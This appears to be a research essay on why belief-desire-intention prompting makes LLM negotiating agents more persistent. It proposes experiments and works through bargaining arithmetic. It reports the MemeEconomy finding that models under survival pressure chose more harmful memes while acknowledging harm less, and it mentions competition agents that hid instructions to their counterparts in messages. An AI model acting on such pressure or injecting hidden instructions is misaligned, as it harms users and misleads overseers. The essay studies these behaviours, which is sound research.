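BDI prompting made agents more persistent in the 2024 Sotopia experiment, but the experiment did not test why. The template might keep reminding the agent of its own goal, or it might make the agent slow to drop that goal once it has committed to it. Perhaps the template matters only because it makes the agent think for longer, or because it helps the agent play an assertive character convincingly. The judge could also explain part of the result if it gives firm speakers low relationship scores. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the most useful experiments are ones where they predict different results.

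### Repeating one side's goal

A Sotopia agent has its private goal in its context from the start, and an own-state template makes it restate that goal before each line of dialogue. If earlier notes stay in the context, it contains eleven statements of the agent's goal by the time the agent writes its tenth line, while its partner's wishes appear only where the partner has mentioned them. This imbalance could make another demand more likely than a concession.

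Restating the agent's goal might strengthen its influence, or leaving out the partner's goal might make the partner's goal easier to ignore. Either way, an agent prompted to write about its own state should persist more than one prompted to write about its partner's. Hwang and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since their agents wrote mostly about the partner and scored lower on their own goals against plain partners. GPT-4 also yielded more often in the Battle of the Sexes when it had to predict its partner's move.

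Experiments that compare the two kinds of prompt directly offer less support. In Yadav, Lan and colleagues' ultimatum games, proposers that wrote about their own mental states made opening offers that were, on average, 2 cents further from the offer their disposition called for than those of proposers that wrote nothing. If restating a disposition strengthened it, their offers should have been closer. In MindDial, giving agents only their own expected split lowered GPT-4's agreement rate but raised GPT-3.5's.

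The effect of restating a goal might also build up over time. In *MemeEconomy*, agents fill in a BDI template every round, and under survival pressure they must reach a karma target to stay in the simulation. If each restatement strengthened the desire for karma, agents should choose harmful memes increasingly often, because they expect those memes to earn more karma. None of the ten models showed a statistically significant trend, but the estimates are imprecise. GPT-5.1's estimated trend under pressure would raise its share of harmful choices by 12 percentage points over ten rounds, yet it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

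A better test would leave out the BDI headings. Before each reply, the agent would see a sentence about its own goal, a sentence about its partner's likely goal, both, or neither, with neutral sentences added to keep the prompts the same length. A scripted partner would make the same offer at the same point in every conversation. If the agent persists because its goal is repeated, reminding it of that goal should make it refuse more often, even when the partner's goal is also shown. If it persists because the partner's goal is missing, adding that goal should remove most of the effect.

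### Commitment without a rule for stopping

In the BDI model, an intention, unlike a desire, is a commitment, so it needs a rule for when to end it. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three such rules. Its logic represents the future as a branching tree. An outcome is "inevitable" if it happens on every branch and "optional" if it happens on at least one. In the table, φ is the intended outcome, BEL means the agent believes something, GOAL means the agent has it as a goal, ◇ means "eventually" and ¬ means "not".

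| Type of commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | A buyer who intends to get a chair for $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | Keeps trying until it believes it has the chair for $80 |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | Also stops if it no longer believes that the seller could ever accept $80 |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | Also stops if paying $80 is no longer its goal, perhaps because it would rather please the seller |

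An open-minded buyer also stops when $80 seems impossible, because Rao and Georgeff require agents to believe that their goals are achievable.

Suppose the seller offers $85 but might still come down. A single-minded buyer has no reason to drop its intention, because $80 is still possible, so it keeps pressing without being greedy or hostile. A blindly committed buyer would continue even after the seller had convincingly ruled out $80. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no intention lasts forever. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, since it has no other way to stop. There is no such guarantee in real negotiations, and a Sotopia episode ends after 20 turns whether or not anyone has agreed.

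Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, had already set out conditions for dropping a goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, explain that an agent has a persistent goal φ when three conditions hold:

- The agent has chosen that φ should become true later.
- It believes that φ is not true yet.
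- It will not drop its choice until it believes either that φ has come true or that φ never will.

This rule for dropping a goal is close to single-minded commitment. Cohen and Levesque also allow a "relativized" commitment, which the agent may drop if another condition holds. For example, a buyer could be committed to $80 only as long as its roommate still wants a chair.

The buyer can follow all of these rules without repeating the same demand. Creel and colleagues separate a commitment from a plan for carrying it out. Their stronger sense of intention also requires an agent to believe that its present action will bring about what it wants. After three refusals, the buyer may stop believing that asking again will work. It can then drop that plan but stay committed to $80, perhaps offering to take the chair away today in return for that price.

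How an agent words its intention also affects its willingness to compromise. "I intend to get the chair for $80" rules out $85, but "I intend to find a chair I can afford" does not. Rao and Georgeff mention agents that may change their ends but will not reconsider a means once they have chosen it. A negotiator usually needs to do the opposite, holding to what it ultimately needs while staying flexible about the terms.

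A BDI prompt probably does not create commitment in any of these senses. The model writes a new intention on every turn, and nothing requires it to keep the previous one, so in one respect it is less committed than even an open-minded agent. But if its earlier notes remain in the context, the model may tend to continue in the same direction. Without a stopping rule in the prompt to prevent this, its behavior could look like blind commitment.

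Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain that an agent that reconsiders at every step spends time it could use to act, while one that never reconsiders may pursue a plan that no longer makes sense. They suggest reconsidering when something potentially significant changes. In a bargaining conversation, a new offer or a firm refusal would qualify.

The experiments provide little evidence for the commitment explanation, because agents also persist without writing any intentions. Plain GPT-4 chose its favourite option in all ten rounds against a partner that took turns. In the ultimatum game, Claude Opus 4.8, playing a greedy proposer against a fair responder, held out until the fifth round whether or not it answered mental-state questions. Agents under survival pressure in *MemeEconomy* named karma as their priority in the first round and kept to it, which resembles an early commitment.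 However, the instruction to survive stayed the same throughout, so the agents could have chosen the same priority independently in each round.

Researchers could test this explanation by comparing three versions of the own-state template: one that deletes the agent's earlier notes after each turn, one that keeps them, and one that keeps them but adds a rule for reconsidering. Under this rule, the agent might check after each message whether its intention is still achievable and whether the new offer meets the same need. If earlier intentions cause the persistence, agents should be most persistent when the notes remain and there is no rule. A separate group should receive the rule without the BDI template, because mentioning other ways to meet a need already hints at compromise.

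Some dialogue software already includes a reconsideration rule. In Yang (2026), *Proactive AI*, an assistant can plan messages hours or days ahead but must recheck each one against the latest context before sending it. For example, it might plan to wish a user luck on the morning of an interview, then have to revise or withdraw the message if the user reports that the interview is cancelled. The system stores unsent messages separately from the conversation, and ordinary software controls when the assistant may send them. A negotiating agent could store its intentions in the same way and recheck them whenever an offer arrives, which would restore part of the classical BDI cycle that a prompt leaves out.

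### Longer thought or better acting

Perhaps any extra deliberation makes an agent favour itself. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, GPT-4o contributed much less often after writing several reasoning steps. Agents in the 2024 Sotopia experiment also seem to have become more persistent under every reasoning strategy, although BDI had the largest effect. This would fit a general effect of deliberation, with a further effect from the BDI categories.

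However, Hwang and colleagues' agents also wrote a paragraph before each line of dialogue, and their relationship scores rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it. Results from the public goods game may also transfer poorly to Sotopia, because Li and Shirado left the objective open, whereas Sotopia agents receive a goal at the outset. An agent told to buy a chair for $80 needs little reasoning to work out that a low price serves its goal.

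To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to compare BDI agents with agents that reason freely at the same length and agents that write irrelevant text. Suppose agents refuse a reasonable offer 30% of the time with no private text or with irrelevant text, 40% with free reasoning, and 55% with BDI. Reasoning would then account for 10 percentage points of the increase and the BDI categories for the other 15. If free reasoning also produced 55%, the BDI categories would have no additional effect on refusals.

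Alternatively, the template may help the agent stay in character. Believability rose in the 2024 experiment, and people playing Sotopia held to their goals more firmly than GPT-4 did. If cooperative training makes models play selfish roles less selfishly than the role requires, as Yadav, Lan and colleagues suspect, then keeping such an agent in character would make it compromise less. The template should also make an agent playing a generous character more generous.

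The small test with newer models mostly showed the opposite, with agents moving away from their assigned dispositions. When GPT-5.4 nano agents answered questions about both players' mental states, greedy proposers facing greedy responders kept less of the money than before. Selfless Gemini 2.5 Pro responders rejected low offers that their role told them to accept. With only ten games per condition, these results cannot rule out that agents would follow their roles more closely with another model or with a template that asks only about the agent itself.

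A proper test needs a character whose personality conflicts with its goal. In the camping scenario, researchers could give a timid, peace-loving character and a stubborn one the same goal of keeping the blanket. If BDI mainly improves acting, the timid camper should become more hesitant or find a gentle way to ask, while the stubborn one should become firmer. If BDI works by repeating the goal, both should hold on to the blanket for longer. Researchers could then give both characters the goal of keeping their friend warm. Repeating this goal should make them more generous, whereas they should become less generous if deliberation generally favours the self.

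### A judge that marks down firmness

A language-model judge may give a lower relationship score when someone refuses an offer, even though the other person might think the refusal reasonable. Relationship scores could therefore fall without the agents becoming less willing to compromise. The judge's scoring could also explain the reported persistence, but only if the researchers inferred persistence from those scores rather than from what the agents said.

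The judge may be unreliable, since GPT-4's relationship scores in the original Sotopia study correlated only 0.56 with human ratings. But the same study is evidence that the judge doesn't penalize firmness heavily, because people playing against each other pressed their goals and still scored about as well on relationships as GPT-4 did. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, four different judges all gave higher relationship scores to agents that wrote about mental states, so one judge's bias against firmness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

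Tone makes the problem harder to study. A buyer can refuse $85 by saying, "I can't go above $80, but I could collect it this afternoon," or by saying, "$80, or I'm leaving." The price is the same, but the second remark gives a judge an obvious reason to lower the score. A template may encourage such remarks, because an agent that has privately written "I intend to hold out for $80" may repeat this bluntly to the seller instead of looking for a polite way to ask.

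Researchers could write conversations in which the buyer concedes or refuses, either warmly or bluntly, and have both people and language models score all four versions. If the models mark down the warm refusal much more than people do, they are penalising firmness itself. If both groups give low marks only to the blunt versions, the template may need better instructions about tone but no change to its goals. People could also rescore the original BDI transcripts. Subtracting the drop in their scores from the drop GPT-4 found would show how much of it came from using GPT-4 as the judge.

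### Whether the written intention controls the reply

Repetition and commitment can affect an agent only if its private text influences what it does next. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes systems that only interpret themselves as having goals from systems that also change their behaviour to achieve those goals. A language model of either kind can produce a plausible goal statement, so the statement alone does not show which kind it is.

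The *MemeEconomy* researchers put a number on the gap between statement and action. They count the harmful memes that an agent chose and calculate how often it mentioned harm or risk in its belief field when choosing them:

Acknowledgement rate = harmful choices with harm or risk mentioned / all harmful choices

The table gives the results for five of the ten models, in percentages.

| Model | Harmful choices, low pressure | Harmful choices, survival pressure | Acknowledgement, low pressure | Acknowledgement, survival pressure |
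|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39.1 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.1 | 44.8 | 100.0 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6 | 44.4 | 57.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.3 | 57.6 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 72.4 | 84.8 | 28.6 | 39.3 |

Survival pressure increased harmful choices in every model, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Acknowledgement of harm usually fell, sometimes by more than half, although Gemma3-27B's rose. Some of these percentages probably come from very few choices. For example, GPT-5.1's figures would fit nine acknowledgements out of nine under low pressure and six out of fourteen under survival pressure. The researchers also detect acknowledgement with a fixed list of words, so they may miss one that is worded unusually, or count a remark about the risk of losing karma as concern about harm.

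A model may recognise a harm without stating it. When models judged 92 memes on their own, they called 81 harmful. Under pressure in the simulation, they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. The researchers rightly caution that the text does not prove what a model internally recognises. Such evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that pressure changes what the model wants.

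In another version, the agent advised a client instead of investing for itself. Across the three models tested, acknowledgement of the harm rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points, and harmful choices rose by 9.1 points. Admitting the harm evidently did not restrain the agents. But every agent in *MemeEconomy* used the BDI format, so the experiment cannot show whether filling in the fields changed their choices.

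A number-guessing game makes it easier to check whether an agent's statements and actions agree. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi use one called the p-beauty contest to study BDI in language models, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues). Each player typically names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average. If p is two thirds and a player believes the average will be 60, it should name about 40. A player that expects others to reason this way should go lower, to about 27, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way indefinitely, they all arrive at 0.

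A player that writes "I believe the average will be 60, I want to win, and I intend to name 60" has contradicted itself, which simple arithmetic can detect because two-thirds of 60 is 40. Repeated rounds could also test whether a player stays committed to a plan after its beliefs change. Suppose the player names 40 and the average turns out to be 30. If it now expects another average of 30, it should name 20. If it writes down the new expectation but stays at 40, it is persisting even though it has no partner to resist or relationship to protect. However, the players have nothing to divide, so the game doesn't test bargaining, and a perfectly consistent player might still be a poor negotiator.

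Changing a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text, gives more direct evidence that mental-state information can affect its replies. *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind* trained a second model, called a decoder, to answer questions about a conversation from Llama 3's internal states. Using the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter version, the decoder correctly ranked both campers' priorities in 46 of 100 CaSiNo negotiations. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, because each camper can rank the three items in six ways. The decoder may do some of the inference itself, so this result does not prove that Llama uses the information.

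The researchers therefore also adjusted Llama until the decoder could read a chosen belief, desire or intention from its internal states. The adjusted and unadjusted models each wrote the next remark in a negotiation, and three language models judged which remark was closer to what the human negotiator had said. They chose the adjusted model's remark in 67% of comparisons for the 3-billion-parameter model and 63% for the larger one, compared with about 50% expected if the adjustment had no effect.

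Changing the information changed the replies, which is stronger evidence than only reading the information. But the change also gave the model a hint. In the intention tests, the researchers chose the intention from the label of the human remark that the model was trying to match. They also did not measure concessions, and an intention that researchers impose on a model's internal states may work differently from one the model writes itself.

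Editing the written intention would address the question about BDI prompting more directly. Researchers could stop a negotiation just after the agent writes its private note, make several copies, and change one line in some of them. "I intend to hold out for $80" might become "I intend to accept $85," while everything else stays the same. In the earlier notation, this compares P(u | m, H) with P(u | m′, H), where m′ is the edited note. If the agent accepts $85 in 20% of the original copies and 80% of the edited ones, the written intention has a large effect, but if it accepts in about 20% of both, the note has little effect. Editing the belief or desire line instead would show which part of the template most affects the agent's decision.

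### When refusing to compromise is right

An agent that negotiates for someone else should sometimes refuse to compromise. Suppose the antique-chair seller wants $90 and already has a firm offer of $88 from another buyer, which is her fallback. If a new buyer proposes $85 as a fair middle price, her agent should refuse, even though an observer unaware of the other offer may think it stubborn. Accommodating agents often accept such offers. GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in nearly all of Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, but in about two thirds of them somebody accepted less than their fallback.

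Above the fallback, the decision depends on what the agent could lose. Let f be the fallback, x the offer on the table and y the price it hopes to get by refusing. If the other party will either agree to y, with probability p, or leave, refusing is worthwhile on average when

p > (x − f) / (y − f)

Suppose the seller's only alternative is a dealer who would pay $70. If the buyer offers $85 and she wants $90, she should hold out only if the buyer is more than 75% likely to agree, because (85 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.75. If the dealer would pay $84, a chance of about 17% is enough. The same refusal can therefore be reckless or sensible depending on the value of her alternative, which most Sotopia scenarios leave out.

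The buyer may also refuse $90 but stay and pay $85, in which case the seller loses little by asking. This is why Claude Opus 4.8 could safely press its demand for four rounds of the ultimatum game and compromise in the fifth. An agent can persist in this way and still reach a deal, as long as it can identify its last chance to do so.

The seller may also value her relationship with the buyer. If the buyer is a neighbour and she would give up $10 to avoid a quarrel, a failed sale is worth $60 to her instead of $70. She should then hold out for $90 only if the chance of success is above 83%. The seller should decide how much avoiding a quarrel is worth, and an agent makes that decision for her if it gives away her money to seem pleasant or starts a quarrel over the last $5.

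Open-minded commitment, which lets an agent drop a goal it no longer wants, is risky here because a persuasive partner can talk the agent out of something its user still wants. Some agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition went beyond persuasion and hid instructions to the other side in their messages. A relativized commitment is safer because the agent would keep a goal for as long as its user wants it, and only the user could change the fallback. The agent could still revise its demands and accept any offer that served the user better than holding out.

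Researchers can distinguish useful firmness from stubbornness by giving agents a known fallback and varying the final offer. If only money is at stake, an agent with a fallback of $70 should refuse a final offer of $65 and accept one of $75. Running this test with and without an own-state template would show which refusals the template adds. Extra refusals at $65 would protect the user, but each extra refusal at $75 would cost the user $5.
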